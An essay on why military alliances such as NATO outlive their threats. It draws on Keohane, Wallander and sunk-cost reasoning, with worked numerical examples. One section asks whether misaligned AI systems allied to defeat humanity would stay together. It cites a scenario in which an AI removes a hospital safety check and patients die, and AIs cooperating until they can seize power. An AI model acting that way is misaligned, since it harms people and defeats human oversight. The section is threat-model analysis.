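# Institutional assets and sunk costs as reasons alliances outlive their threats, and whether they would hold an AI coalition together

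## Why alliances are expected to end with the threat, and why some do not

An alliance is a commitment between states to give each other military support against outsiders in stated circumstances. States usually make such commitments to meet a danger they would rather not face alone, and many alliances have ended when the danger passed, but some have survived. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which the United States, Canada and ten European states founded in 1949 chiefly against the Soviet Union, still exists more than three decades after the Soviet Union broke up. Scholars of international relations have offered several explanations. Institutionalists point to the headquarters, staffs, procedures and infrastructure that allies build together, which cost a great deal to create and less to keep. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have raised a similar question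 about whether anything would hold AI systems with different goals together if they joined forces to defeat humanity and won.

### What counts as an alliance

Whether alliances outlive their threats depends partly on how "alliance" is defined. In 1987 the political scientist Stephen Walt counted any formal or informal security cooperation between sovereign states. Duffield (2012), in *Alliances*, objects that this definition covers almost anything, including diplomatic support and economic aid. It also blurs the line between alliances and collective security arrangements, whose members promise to oppose aggression by one another. These arrangements keep their purpose when an outside enemy collapses, so counting them as alliances would make alliances look more durable than they are. Databases have the same problem. One comprehensive list has 648 "alliances" between 1815 and 2003, but Duffield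 counts only 277 of them as offensive or defensive alliances; the rest are promises not to attack, to stay neutral or to consult.

*Why Alliances Endure or Collapse* (Walt, 1997) defines an alliance narrowly, as mutual military support against an outsider. The definition includes unwritten understandings, because the existence of a treaty is a poor guide to how committed the members are.

### The realist expectation

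Realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and the search for security in a world with no government above them, expect an alliance to last about as long as the threat behind it. A state gives up some autonomy when it joins, because it may have to fight in someone else's quarrel and comes to depend on forces it does not command. A government will accept this while it faces an outside danger that it cannot meet alone, or that would be harder to meet alone. When the danger shrinks, the benefit of membership shrinks too, but the loss of autonomy remains. At some point the government does better by leaving or by staying a member in name only.

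The two versions of this argument disagree about what the danger is. In balance-of-power theory, which Kenneth Waltz (a different scholar from Walt) set out in 1979, the danger is power itself. Weaker states combine against a much stronger one whatever its intentions, since intentions can change. In Walt's balance-of-threat theory, the danger also depends on geographical proximity, offensive capability and perceived intentions. These factors help explain why France, West Germany, Britain and Japan allied with the United States during the Cold War, even though the American side was stronger on many measures. The Soviet Union was nearer, had massive ground forces and professed a hostile ideology.

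The two theories also differ on when alliances weaken. If states ally against power, an alliance should loosen when the adversary declines, or when one ally grows strong enough to alarm the others. If they ally against threats, it may loosen even while the adversary has as many tanks as before, provided the allies come to believe that the adversary no longer intends to use them.

The pressures that end alliances should be strongest after victory in war. Davis's *Victims of Success?* sets out the two reasons realists usually give. The winners have spoils to divide, and each must worry about who gets more, because an ally that takes two-thirds of the gains may later use the surplus against the other. Defeating the common enemy also leaves the allies as the strongest remaining states, so each becomes the most likely source of the next threat to the others. Friendly relations do little to reassure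 them, since no government can bind its successors.

Davis tests this reasoning against the victorious great-power coalitions from 1814 to 1945. It fits only one of the cases usually cited for it, the Second World War coalition, and Davis finds even that fit imperfect. The powers that beat Napoleon renewed their alliance in November 1815 and brought France itself into the arrangement three years later. When victors did fall out, Davis attributes the quarrel to political and ideological differences, especially over the principles on which to base the peace.

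The finding weakens the claim that victors *must* turn on one another. It is weaker evidence against the simpler claim that alliances need a threat, because the allies of 1815 still feared a French revival and renewed their treaty partly to guard against one. The sample is also small and limited to great powers, as Davis acknowledges.

### The puzzle

NATO's survival after 1991 is a familiar difficulty for the realist view. Prominent realists, including Waltz and John Mearsheimer, expected the alliance to end sooner or later once the Soviet Union had gone. *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (Wallander, 2000) starts from the fact that NATO still existed a decade later. By 2012, Duffield counted twelve new members and combat operations from Bosnia to Afghanistan. Waltz's prediction was that NATO would lose its significance even if the name lingered, so it is hard to say exactly what would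 have refuted it. The Warsaw Pact, the rival Soviet-led alliance, also had an organisation but did not survive. Duffield points out that scholars built several of the theories that explain NATO's survival with NATO in mind, so their fit with NATO is weak evidence for them, and better evidence has to come from other alliances.

### Institutions and their costs

Institutionalists observe that some alliances are also institutions. Wallander defines an institution as a lasting and connected set of rules that assigns roles to its members and constrains what they do. For example, five farms that own a combine harvester together have a small institution: a rota, a rule about who goes first when rain is forecast, and an understanding that whoever breaks a part pays for it.

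An institutional asset is anything of this kind that the members have built and can use. For the farms, it would include the rota, the shed and the mechanic who comes on Thursdays. Wallander applies the term to norms, rules and procedures. Duffield extends it to NATO's civilian staff and its military planning and command structure. The wider use suits the subject better because much of the argument about NATO concerns that staff and structure.

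Transaction costs are the costs of reaching an agreement and enforcing it, as distinct from the cost of what is agreed. *Transaction Costs* (Allen, 1999) distinguishes two uses of the term among economists: the costs of trading across a market, and the costs of establishing and enforcing property rights. The farms face something like both. They spend evenings haggling over the rota, then have to make sure nobody keeps the machine an extra day. Allies haggle over who contributes what, then check whether the contributions arrive. An institution is useful largely because it reduces this work, since members who already have a procedure for deciding and a routine for sharing information do not have to start again with every new problem.

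The remaining concepts concern whether to keep an institution. Suppose the farms paid 200,000 euros for the harvester and could sell it today for 80,000. The other 120,000 is a sunk cost: no later decision can recover it, so it gives them no reason either to keep the machine or to sell it. The maintenance cost is the 10,000 a year they spend on servicing and insurance. The replacement cost is what it would take to build an equivalent from nothing: the price of another machine, a lost season while they wait for it, and the risk that the five neighbours have quarrelled in the meantime and never agree on a new rota.

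Whether the farms should keep the harvester depends on whether they will need it. If they still grow wheat, the upkeep is small compared with the trouble of starting again, and they will probably keep it. If they have all switched to dairy, even 10,000 a year is too much, and the price of a new harvester doesn't matter because nobody wants one. Likewise, the expense of rebuilding a military headquarters, however great, is a reason to keep it only for allies who have a use for it or think it likely enough that they will need one later.

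Wallander uses "sunk costs" as a label for the whole argument that an alliance persists because it already exists. The label can mislead, because the serious version of that argument compares maintaining an alliance with replacing it and does not depend on money already spent. People sometimes hold on to things because of what they paid for them, and governments may do the same. Walt allows for this by distinguishing alliances that last because their members are still better off inside from those that last because of misperception, domestic politics or error.

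### Rival explanations of survival

The most general institutionalist position, which goes back to Robert Keohane's work of the 1980s, is that existing institutions are easier to keep than new ones are to create, so members tend to adapt what they have when circumstances change. Wallander agrees but thinks this is incomplete, because it cannot explain why the Warsaw Pact disappeared. She argues that whether an institution adapts depends on the kind of assets it has. A general asset, such as a procedure for reaching decisions, serves many purposes and can be used for a new task. A specific asset is worth much more in one relationship, place or task than in any other, and it remains useful after circumstances change only if it happens to suit the new problem.

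Another explanation is that an alliance's staff try to preserve it because their careers and convictions depend on it. Walt extends this to the retired officials, officers and analysts around NATO who have spent their working lives on the alliance.

Realists reply to all of these arguments that whether an alliance lasts depends on interests and power. In their view, states keep an institution when it serves a purpose they already have or when a strong member wants it kept, and the institution itself explains little. These positions partly overlap. Duffield, for example, concludes that neither new threats nor NATO's ability to deal with them would have been reason enough on its own to keep the alliance.

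### The question about AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario with commentary, describes a mild case in which an AI updating a hospital network's drug-dispensing software removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster, and four patients die. The scenario uses the term "adversarially misaligned" only for a worse case, in which a system has settled long-term goals that conflict with its makers' goals and understands that it must work against its makers to achieve its own.

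Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system of that sort to come into conflict with people almost regardless of its goals, because it would compete with people for resources and people could shut it down or retrain it.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against the hope that several artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems about as capable as people across the board, would keep each other in check. The hope is that if each has its own odd goals, they are misaligned with one another as well as with humanity, and people might reward one for exposing another. The essay's central argument is that advanced AI systems could negotiate with each other faster and more precisely than with people, and might be able to inspect each other's code, so they could agree on how to divide the gains without people taking part. It compares them to rival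 colonial powers, which hated each other but still exploited the same native peoples.

A commenter replied that the colonial powers fought each other constantly, with local tribes on both sides, and that AI systems with some loyalty to humanity would form their own coalition. The historical point seems right and weakens the comparison, but it does not refute the argument about communication.

The same reader's most important objection here was that an AI coalition, meaning two or more misaligned AI systems with different goals that cooperate against humanity, would be a coalition of necessity. The reader compared it to the alliance between Germany and Japan in the Second World War, which would almost certainly have ended in conflict between them had they won. This applies the realist expectation to AI systems. While people control the data centres and can switch systems off, humanity is an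 obstacle that every member of the coalition shares. Once people lose that control, the members no longer share an obstacle, they have to divide what they have won, and each system's strongest rival is its former partner. The AI Futures Project describes each system's best policy as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power."

In some respects, an AI coalition looks more likely to split than an alliance of states. Walt observes that alliances formed to attack someone are generally more fragile than defensive ones, because their purpose ends once the victim is defeated. Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece beat Turkey in the spring of 1913 and were fighting among themselves by the summer. An AI coalition would be partly defensive, since its members would also fear being switched off, but defeating humans would remove that motive too.

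The coalition also could not count on much else that sustains alliances in Walt's account. Shared values can keep states together after a threat has passed, but the members of an AI coalition have different goals by definition. A dominant leader can keep weaker allies in line, but an AI system strong enough to do that might prefer to get rid of them. The remaining reason to stay together would be the assets the systems had built or seized together in order to win. These would be compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), the infrastructure that powers and supplies it, and the code they had written together. On the institutionalist argument, partners might stay together to keep these assets working. Whether they would depends on how hard the assets are to replace and whether one partner could take them for itself.

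AI coalitions of this kind are still hypothetical, so the evidence consists of arguments, analogies with states and a few detailed scenarios. Even the scenarios don't show whether a coalition would last after defeating humanity. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two misaligned systems never defeat humanity. Instead, they agree to a treaty that divides outer space between them and an AI loyal to the United States. The AI Futures Project thinks such a deal could plausibly hold or collapse into war, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

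## The argument that an existing institution is cheaper than a new one

The claim that institutions are easier to keep than to create comes from *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984), a book about trade and money. Keohane wanted to explain why international economic cooperation had not collapsed in the 1970s, when the United States was losing the dominance that had allowed it to set up most of the post-war arrangements. Keohane writes about "regimes", the principles, rules and decision-making procedures that governments expect one another to follow in an area such as tariffs or exchange rates. Later scholars, including Wallander, applied the argument to alliances.

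### Why institutions are hard to create

Keohane starts from economist Ronald Coase's idea that people harmed by someone else's activity can often bargain for a solution. In Keohane's example, soot from a paint factory lands on a laundry's washing. Drying the washing indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, and cleaning up the emissions would cost the factory $10,000. Even if the factory has a legal right to pollute, the laundry can pay it $15,000 to stop, leaving each $5,000 better off. But Coase's result assumes settled law about who is liable, full information on both sides and negotiations that cost nothing. Governments have none of these. No court can reliably hold them to a deal, they hide things from one another, and their negotiations are slow and expensive, so they miss agreements that would benefit all of them.

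A regime reduces these problems, partly by sparing governments a new negotiation over every tariff dispute. Regular meetings and a secretariat help each government understand what the others are doing and intend to do. A government that cheats on one issue can also expect trouble on others, because it deals with the same partners on those issues.

The obstacles that make a regime useful also make it hard to found, because governments have to negotiate it without the information and routines it will later supply. Keohane thinks founding one may take a dominant state that pushes the others along, as the United States did with the International Monetary Fund and the world trade rules after 1945, or a sudden crisis like the one that led to the International Energy Agency. He writes that "the high costs of regime-building help existing regimes to persist." Members can keep a regime going even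 when conditions would have been too poor to found it.

Keohane finds the same asymmetry in a model by the economist Oliver Williamson. A few firms that dominate an industry can settle at a high level of cooperation or a low one, because communication encourages cooperation and a record of cooperation encourages more of it. Firms at the low level need a large improvement in business conditions before they start to cooperate, but firms already at the high level can stay there in conditions much worse than those needed to start.

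The history of the 1970s supports a modest version of the argument. The organisations at the centre of the trade and monetary regimes outlasted American dominance, but both regimes grew weaker. In August 1971 the United States broke the monetary rules it had helped to write at Bretton Woods in 1944. Keohane concludes that regimes "tend to evolve rather than to die", and expects them to decline some time after the conditions that created them disappear. The delay should be longer where governments have built up more institutional assets.

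Wallander adds that governments that scrap an institution may disagree about what should replace it, even if they all want a new one, a danger that Keohane leaves mostly implicit. For example, allies may agree that they need a joint headquarters but each want it on their own soil, and hold out until the talks fail or produce something worse than they had before.

Having more than two parties can make this harder still. Keohane cites work in game theory showing that sometimes no deal among them is stable. Suppose three allies have to divide a fixed sum and any two can outvote the third. If two agree to split it equally, the third can offer either of them 60 per cent to change sides. The ally now left out can then make a better offer, and this can go on indefinitely. Members of an existing institution avoid this repeated bargaining as long as they treat the old bargain as settled.

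### Past spending and replacement cost

Keohane also draws on the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who describes a sunk cost as the "permanently useful resource" that past spending leaves behind. Because this resource makes the old way of doing things cheaper, a new way has to be enough of an improvement to justify throwing the resource away.

If an alliance has spent 10 billion euros on bunkers, a minister who argues for keeping the alliance so that the money isn't wasted is committing the sunk-cost fallacy. The minister could be right to argue instead that a new alliance would have to spend the 10 billion again, but only if it would need such bunkers and they would still cost that much. Technology may have made them cheaper, or disputes among the allies may have made them harder to agree on.

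### The comparison in numbers

The members of an institution can keep it, replace it or act alone. To compare these options, they need to put yearly benefits and one-off costs on the same scale, which economists do by calculating present values. The present value of a sum received every year for ever is that sum divided by the discount rate. At 5 per cent, 4 a year is worth 80 today, because 80 in the bank at 5 per cent interest would pay 4 a year.

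Let V be the yearly benefit of the existing institution, m its yearly upkeep and r the discount rate. Let V′ and m′ be the benefit and upkeep of a new institution, C the replacement cost and q the chance that talks on the new one fail. The members should keep what they have if

(V − m)/r ≥ (1 − q)(V′ − m′)/r − C

and if (V − m)/r is also at least as large as the value of acting alone. The formula assumes that they spend C whether or not the talks succeed, and that failed talks leave them with no benefit at all.

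Suppose the old institution brings in 10 a year and costs 6 a year to run. A new one would bring in 12 for the same running cost, but it would cost 30 to set up and the talks would have a one-in-five chance of failing. The discount rate is 5 per cent and acting alone is worth zero. Keeping the old institution is then worth 4/0.05 = 80, and trying to replace it is worth 0.8 × 6/0.05 − 30 = 66. The members are therefore right to keep the old institution, even though the new one would be better once it was running. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time, except in the last row, where both benefits halve.

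| Case | Keep | Replace | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 80 | 66 | Keep |
| Replacement cost falls to 10 | 80 | 86 | Replace |
| New talks are certain to succeed | 80 | 90 | Replace |
| Discount rate falls to 2 per cent | 200 | 210 | Replace |
| Yearly benefits halve, to 5 (old) and 6 (new) | −20 | −30 | Act alone |

Even after the set-up cost of 30, the new institution would be worth 90 if the talks were sure to succeed, which is enough to justify replacing the old one. The risk of failure takes off another 24, which makes keeping the old institution the better choice. Replacement cost also matters less to members who look far ahead, because they weigh a one-time cost against more years of better service.

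In the last row, the old institution costs more to run than it brings in, so the members leave, no matter how much they once spent on it. If the old institution had become useless but a new one would still bring in 12 a year, they would build the new one. When the need itself has faded, a new one is useless too. Raising C from 30 to 1,000 would make replacement look much worse, but keeping the old institution would still be worth −20. A high replacement cost therefore discourages members from switching to a new institution, but gives them no reason to keep a useless one.

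Keohane points out, however, that governments belong to many regimes at once, so one that leaves a regime may lose its reputation or face retaliation in others. If leaving lowered a member's payoff elsewhere by 25, acting alone would be worth −25, and staying at −20 would be better. This can keep a reluctant member in while its partners still want the institution, but it has little force once they have all lost interest, because then nobody minds the departure.

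### Wallander's objections

Wallander accepts the reasoning but doubts that it explains much. Nobody observes an institution's expected value directly, so when one survives, it is easy to conclude that its members must have thought it worth keeping. An analyst can explain any survival by guessing a high enough C or q, or any collapse by guessing a low enough V.

Her other objection, which led her to look at kinds of assets, is that we cannot use the argument to predict which institutions will survive. It implies only that, other things being equal, alliances with more institutions will last longer.

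The argument would be easier to test if replacement costs were estimated before members decide whether to keep an institution. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) has produced something close to such an estimate for NATO. *Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025) puts the cost of directly replacing key parts of the American contribution at about $1 trillion. However, that figure is for forces, which Europeans would have to pay for even if every NATO committee and headquarters carried on as before. A second IISS report, *A European Way of War Without the United States* (2026), deals more directly with what the institution provides. It finds that European allies match or exceed Russia in several categories of equipment, but that the United States provides a disproportionate share of the functions that turn separate national forces into coordinated ones. The cost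 of replacing those functions is harder to estimate than the cost of replacing equipment.

### Path dependence

The formula treats the old institution's yearly benefit as constant, but that benefit may grow with use. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. Each driver does better on the side that most others use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, even if the other side would have been better.

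Arthur then turns this into a model of two technologies, A and B. Half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose an adopter who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8, and every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. When A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead outweighs the difference of 2, so even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. In the published article that grew out of this work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) adds that people's expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the effect.

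Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applies the idea to political institutions. He defines a process as path dependent when the cost of switching to a once-plausible alternative rises over time. Following Arthur, he attributes this to high set-up costs, learning, the benefits of coordination and people's expectations about what others will do. In an alliance, officers get better at running a joint headquarters the longer they do it, and a common radio standard becomes more useful to each ally as more of the others use it. A government that expects its partners to stay will plan its own forces around theirs, which gives it another reason to stay. In the formula, V rises while V′ does not change. The result can be lock-in, where leaving costs more than staying even though the members would not join today.

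The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that harmful lock-in should be rare, because investors can make money by supporting a better technology through its early losses. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a political institution or raise venture capital for one, and that politicians have shorter time horizons than investors.

The reply partly holds for alliances, since no investor can buy NATO, improve it and sell it at a profit. But an alliance has far fewer members than a road has drivers, and they meet regularly. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right in a single day in 1967, and allies can likewise agree to change a radio standard together. The fear of being the only one to switch should therefore matter less among allies than among drivers, and the effort and risk of negotiating should matter more.

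Arthur's adopters also have to choose A or B, because their old equipment has worn out and they need a replacement. If the islanders gave up cars altogether, they would no longer benefit from all driving on the same side. Allies whose enemy has gone may likewise be able to do without an alliance.

### The value of waiting

Governments rarely know whether a threat has gone for good. Economists have studied a similar problem in business investment. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the familiar rule of investing whenever the benefits exceed the costs is wrong for a project that the investor cannot undo, because it ignores the value of waiting. Caballero and Pindyck treat this value as an extra cost of investing, because a firm that commits money now gives up the chance to wait for new information. The size of this cost depends heavily on how uncertain the future is.

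Closing something down can be just as hard to undo, since anyone who wants to reopen it has to pay the set-up cost again. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, applies this to a firm whose selling price moves up and down at random. The firm should enter only when the price is higher than its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry. It should leave only when the price has fallen below its running cost by more than the interest on the cost of exit. Between those two prices it should stay as it is, in business or out. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit finds that it is significant even when sunk costs are small. Real firms seem to behave this way, since Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses.

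The earlier figures show how this applies to Keohane's argument. Upkeep is 6 a year, and at 5 per cent the interest on a set-up cost of 30 is 1.5 a year. Leaving aside uncertainty and the risk of failed talks, governments would found the institution only if it brought in at least 7.5 a year, but would keep it if it brought in at least 6. An institution that brings in 7 would therefore survive, although nobody would found it today. Uncertainty raises the threshold for founding an institution and lowers the threshold for keeping one, so it can be sensible to keep an institution that brings in somewhat less than 6.

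The value of keeping an institution after its threat has gone depends on the chance that the threat returns. Suppose the benefit has dropped to 5, so the institution loses 1 a year. The table's value of −20 assumes that the benefit never recovers. If the threat returned and stayed, the benefit would go back to 10 and the institution would again be worth 80. Allies who had dissolved it would have to build a new one, worth 66. Keeping the old institution therefore costs 1 a year and is worth an extra 14 when the threat returns. Keeping it is worthwhile if the chance of a return is more than about 7 per cent (1 in 14) each year.

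The calculation changes if rebuilding would leave the allies exposed for several years. IISS warns that an American departure would open such a "window of vulnerability" in Europe. If the danger raised the true cost of replacement from 30 to 60, the new institution would be worth only 36 and having kept the old one would be worth an extra 44. A chance of just over 2 per cent a year would then be enough.

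Wohlforth, in *The Right Choice for NATO*, defends the American commitment to the alliance on roughly these grounds. He expects that "shock therapy" to push Europeans into providing their own defence would save the United States little, and he thinks it unlikely to produce a capable, independent Europe. He argues that "muddling through" preserves a hedge against future threats and has other benefits, such as deterring Russia and providing a base for operations around Eurasia.

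Taken loosely, this reasoning would justify keeping almost any alliance forever, since some threat might always appear. It is convincing only when upkeep is low, rebuilding is slow or risky, and the threat has a real chance of returning. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia kept a large army and thousands of nuclear weapons, so NATO's members had some reason to wait before disbanding the alliance. Allies who had destroyed their enemy beyond recovery would have no reason to keep an alliance as a hedge against it, though they might still want one against another enemy.

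## The argument that survival depends on the kind of assets

Wallander objected that an analyst could use Keohane's argument to explain any outcome after the event. Her alternative is to list an alliance's staffs, procedures and deployments while the threat still exists, and ask what else each would be good for. The answers should help to predict whether the alliance will survive when the threat goes.

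### Specific and general assets

Wallander bases her distinction between specific and general assets on Oliver Williamson's idea of asset specificity. A lorry can carry anybody's goods, but a pipeline from a gas field to a single town is nearly worthless if the town stops buying gas. The owner accepts that risk because the pipeline delivers gas more cheaply than lorries could. Specific assets usually serve their purpose better than general ones, but they lose more value when that purpose changes.

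Allies make similar investments. If they adopt a common radio standard, their forces can talk to each other easily, but working with anyone else becomes harder by comparison. Wallander's clearest example is the system of naval bases that the United States kept in the western Pacific during the Cold War. A base cannot move, depends on a host government and suits particular ships and operations. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the bases would be worth their upkeep only if they helped with another problem in the same region, such as China. An aircraft carrier can sail to another ocean, work with other allies and take on a wider range of missions, so Wallander considers it a more general asset than a base.

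Military assets differ in how easily they can be moved, and this difference of degree matters to military planners. *The Path Forward for Alliance Modernization and Redesigning the U.S.-South Korea Alliance*, from the Korea Economic Institute (KEI), describes how the United States moved Patriot interceptors and parts of a larger missile-defence system from South Korea to the Middle East for the Iran war of 2026. The bases that had housed them could not be moved.

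Allies face a trade-off between specialised and general assets. Suppose they can spend 6 a year on either of two military organisations. A specialised one brings in 12 a year while the threat lasts and 2 afterwards, and a general one brings in 9 and then 8. During the threat, the specialised organisation has a net benefit of 6 a year and the general one 3. Afterwards, the specialised one loses 4 a year, while the general one still gains 2. At the 5 per cent discount rate used earlier, keeping the specialised organisation is then worth −80 and keeping the general one is worth 40. Allies who expect their enemy to last therefore have good reason to specialise, even though the alliance will be harder to save if they are wrong.

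### Threats, risks and mistrust

An asset's value after the threat has gone depends on what problem comes next. Wallander had worked on this with Keohane in a 1999 essay, "Risk, Threat, and Security Institutions", reprinted in *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (Keohane 2002). They say a state faces a *threat* when another state has the means to harm it and seems to intend to. It faces a *risk* when it has no such enemy but could still end up in danger. The standard example is the security dilemma. One state buys tanks to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether they are for defence and buys some too, and both end up less safe.

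Wallander and Keohane compare threats to the prisoner's dilemma and risks to the coordination problem, both from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so an agreement needs some way to punish cheating. In a coordination problem, both sides would keep an agreement once they had one, but they may never reach it because each holds out for the version it prefers.

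The remedies differ too. States facing a threat need pooled forces and believable promises to fight. They also need to exclude the enemy, because a member planning an attack can use the organisation's rules to delay or veto a response. To manage a risk, states need information, mediation and the presence of the states that might cause trouble, since shutting out a nervous neighbour may make it more nervous.

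Wallander distinguishes three classes of institutional asset. Some are specific to an external threat, such as a mutual defence pledge or a force designed to stop one particular army. Others are specific to mistrust and instability among the members. A multinational command, for example, makes it hard for any one member to prepare for war alone. The third class is general assets, which include ways of sharing information and procedures for discussing problems, making decisions and carrying them out.

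An alliance with only threat-specific assets should end with the threat. One that also has assets for managing mistrust should keep a purpose, because its members' worries about one another never depended entirely on the enemy. General assets should make it easier to take on new work, but the members still need a problem they want to solve together.

Wallander and Keohane call an alliance that deals with both threats and risks a "hybrid". They call rules and practices "portable" if members can easily use them for something else. Their example is the March of Dimes, an American charity that began by fighting polio. When a vaccine made that work largely unnecessary, the charity turned to birth defects, because its real skill was raising money. In Bosnia, by contrast, United Nations peacekeepers could negotiate ceasefires and deliver relief, as they had elsewhere, but they had no practice in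 coercing armies that wanted to go on fighting, and the mission collapsed.

The essay applies these ideas to the coalitions that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. From 1812, the powers fighting Napoleon kept senior ministers in almost continuous session, partly to stop one another from making separate deals with France. After the war they used similar habits of consultation to manage their own disputes, which historians call the Concert of Europe. The victors of 1918 had much less to build on, and the founders of the League of Nations had to start almost from nothing. Britain and France had set up a Supreme War Council only in November 1917, and even Ferdinand Foch, whom they put in charge of the western front the following spring, could not give orders to subordinate commanders. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never had a joint command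 covering all three, or an agreed way of settling their differences over Eastern Europe, and by 1947 the Soviet Union and its former allies were adversaries.

Wallander and Keohane do not claim to have tested their hypotheses, and these cases could not show whether they are right. The wartime allies of 1945 lacked shared institutions but also had good reason to fear each other, and either could explain their split. The powers of 1815 had better institutions, but they also wanted much the same kind of Europe. Wallander and Keohane concede that conflicting interests might have broken up the League even if it had grown out of a closer wartime alliance.

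### NATO's assets during the Cold War

Wallander examines the case of NATO in detail. The treaty of April 1949 created only one body, the North Atlantic Council, in which representatives of the members meet. The allies added the other institutions after North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and they began to worry about a similar attack in Europe. In 1951 they set up a military headquarters, Supreme Headquarters Allied Powers Europe (SHAPE), under an American general. They also created a civilian staff and the post of secretary-general.

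The allies needed West German troops to defend Western Europe, but several of them feared a German army almost as much as a Soviet one. A plan for a common European army failed in the French parliament in 1954. Under the bargain that followed, the United States and Britain promised to keep troops on the continent, and West Germany promised to rearm in a way its neighbours could accept. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 and agreed not to create its own general staff, which in effect put its forces under NATO's supreme commander. Wallander concludes that the allies built many of NATO's institutions to reassure one another, and would have wanted some of them even without a Soviet threat.

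Her sorting of the assets, slightly shortened, looks like this:

| General | Specific to the external threat | Specific to mistrust and instability |
|---|---|---|
| North Atlantic Council and civilian staff | Pledge of mutual defence (Article 5 of the treaty) | Political and military integration among members |
| Procedures for consultation | Flexible response: the strategy and its weapons | Multinational command and forces |
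| SHAPE and the integrated command | Forward deployment | Defence policy made jointly, above the national level |
| Equipment and procedures that work together | High readiness | Civilian and democratic control of the military |
| Logistics, air defence and common infrastructure | | |

The integrated command counts as a general asset because any operation by several countries needs the work it did from day to day, whether the aim is to stop a Soviet invasion or to police a ceasefire. Governments kept most of their forces under national command and assigned particular units to a NATO commander for exercises or in agreed emergencies. The headquarters therefore had few troops of its own and specialised in putting multinational forces together. It worked out which units should go where, how to supply them, and who would take orders from whom.

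Flexible response had a much narrower use. By the 1960s Soviet missiles could reach American cities, and Europeans doubted that an American president would risk those cities to save theirs. The allies responded by keeping many shorter-range nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a conventional war might escalate, step by step, to the American strategic arsenal. These weapons had little use except to deter a massive invasion. Forward deployment was similarly specific, since it placed allied troops in West Germany, ready to fight from the first hours of a Soviet attack. It made little sense once nobody expected one.

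The categories overlap. The integrated command appears in the general column, while "multinational command", which is largely the same set of headquarters, appears in the column for mistrust. One asset can serve two purposes, but then the label describes a use rather than the asset itself. Forward deployment is also hard to classify. In 1990 and 1991 the United States sent VII Corps, which had been guarding southern Germany, to fight Iraq. Its position in Germany was specific to the Soviet threat, but its tanks and crews could be used elsewhere.

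### What changed after 1990

Wallander set out beforehand which findings would support her model and which would count against it.

| Kind of asset | Would support the model | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the Soviet threat | NATO sheds them | NATO survives by using them on new problems |
| General | Members use them on new problems | Members cannot use them on new problems |
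| Specific to mistrust and instability | NATO builds its changes since 1990 on them | NATO builds its changes on something else |

She then read NATO's documents and interviewed one defence analyst and fifteen American officials who had worked on the changes between 1991 and 1999.

The evidence on threat-specific assets is the easiest to check, because much of it is numerical. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and the European members cut their own forces by more than 500,000. NATO also reduced its shorter-range nuclear weapons by 80 per cent. In 1990 it kept between 70 and 90 per cent of its units ready to fight within two days. By 1999 only 35 to 60 per cent had to be ready even within thirty days. These cuts fit the model, but they also fit most other theories, under which allies would spend less on defence against an enemy that no longer existed.

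Wallander's evidence on general assets comes mainly from Bosnia, where war broke out in 1992. At first NATO was not much use there, because its staffs had planned and practised only for defending members' territory, and many of the members' politicians and officers did not want it to do anything else. In 1993 it began enforcing a ban on military flights, with both the UN and NATO having a say over the use of force. Officials remembered this arrangement as a bad experience, and afterwards the members insisted on a single chain of command.

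After the Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in late 1995, NATO ran the peacekeeping force from the existing headquarters of its rapid reaction corps. It divided the territory into national sectors, as it had done in West Germany. It also approved missions through the same process it had used throughout the Cold War. A member raises the matter in the Council, the Council asks the Military Committee for a plan, and the member governments then debate the plan and decide.

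The allies also reorganised the command, cutting the number of headquarters from 65 to 20. In 1994 they approved the combined joint task force, a mobile headquarters that NATO could put together for a particular mission. Wallander treats these changes as NATO adapting a general asset. The cuts also suggest that much of the Cold War command had been less general than that label implies, since more than two-thirds of its headquarters were no longer needed. The smaller command could still plan and run a joint operation.

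Some of the assets that officials valued most were mundane, such as the "silence procedure". When the secretary-general's office wants a decision, it sends the members a memo saying that it will go ahead unless one of them objects. Governments have come to dislike "breaking silence", so these proposals tend to pass. A government with mild doubts usually says nothing, because objecting would mean stopping the whole alliance on its own. The procedure takes almost no effort and works for any subject. A new organisation could adopt the rule on its first day, but its members would take much longer to develop the same reluctance to object.

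The assets for managing mistrust mattered most in NATO's dealings with its former enemies. In 1991 the allies created a council for talks with the former members of the Warsaw Pact. It soon disappointed the newcomers, because the real decisions still happened elsewhere and the council had no military work to do. In 1994 NATO therefore started Partnership for Peace, a set of agreements with individual countries on joint planning, training and exercises. The program's designers wanted non-members to cooperate in the same practical ways that had brought the members' own armed forces together.

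SHAPE had to share technical standards that it had kept secret for forty years from the countries now joining. It was reluctant at first, but a joint exercise would not work if one country's fuel hoses did not fit another's nozzles. By 1999, partner countries that sent troops to Kosovo already knew the procedures.

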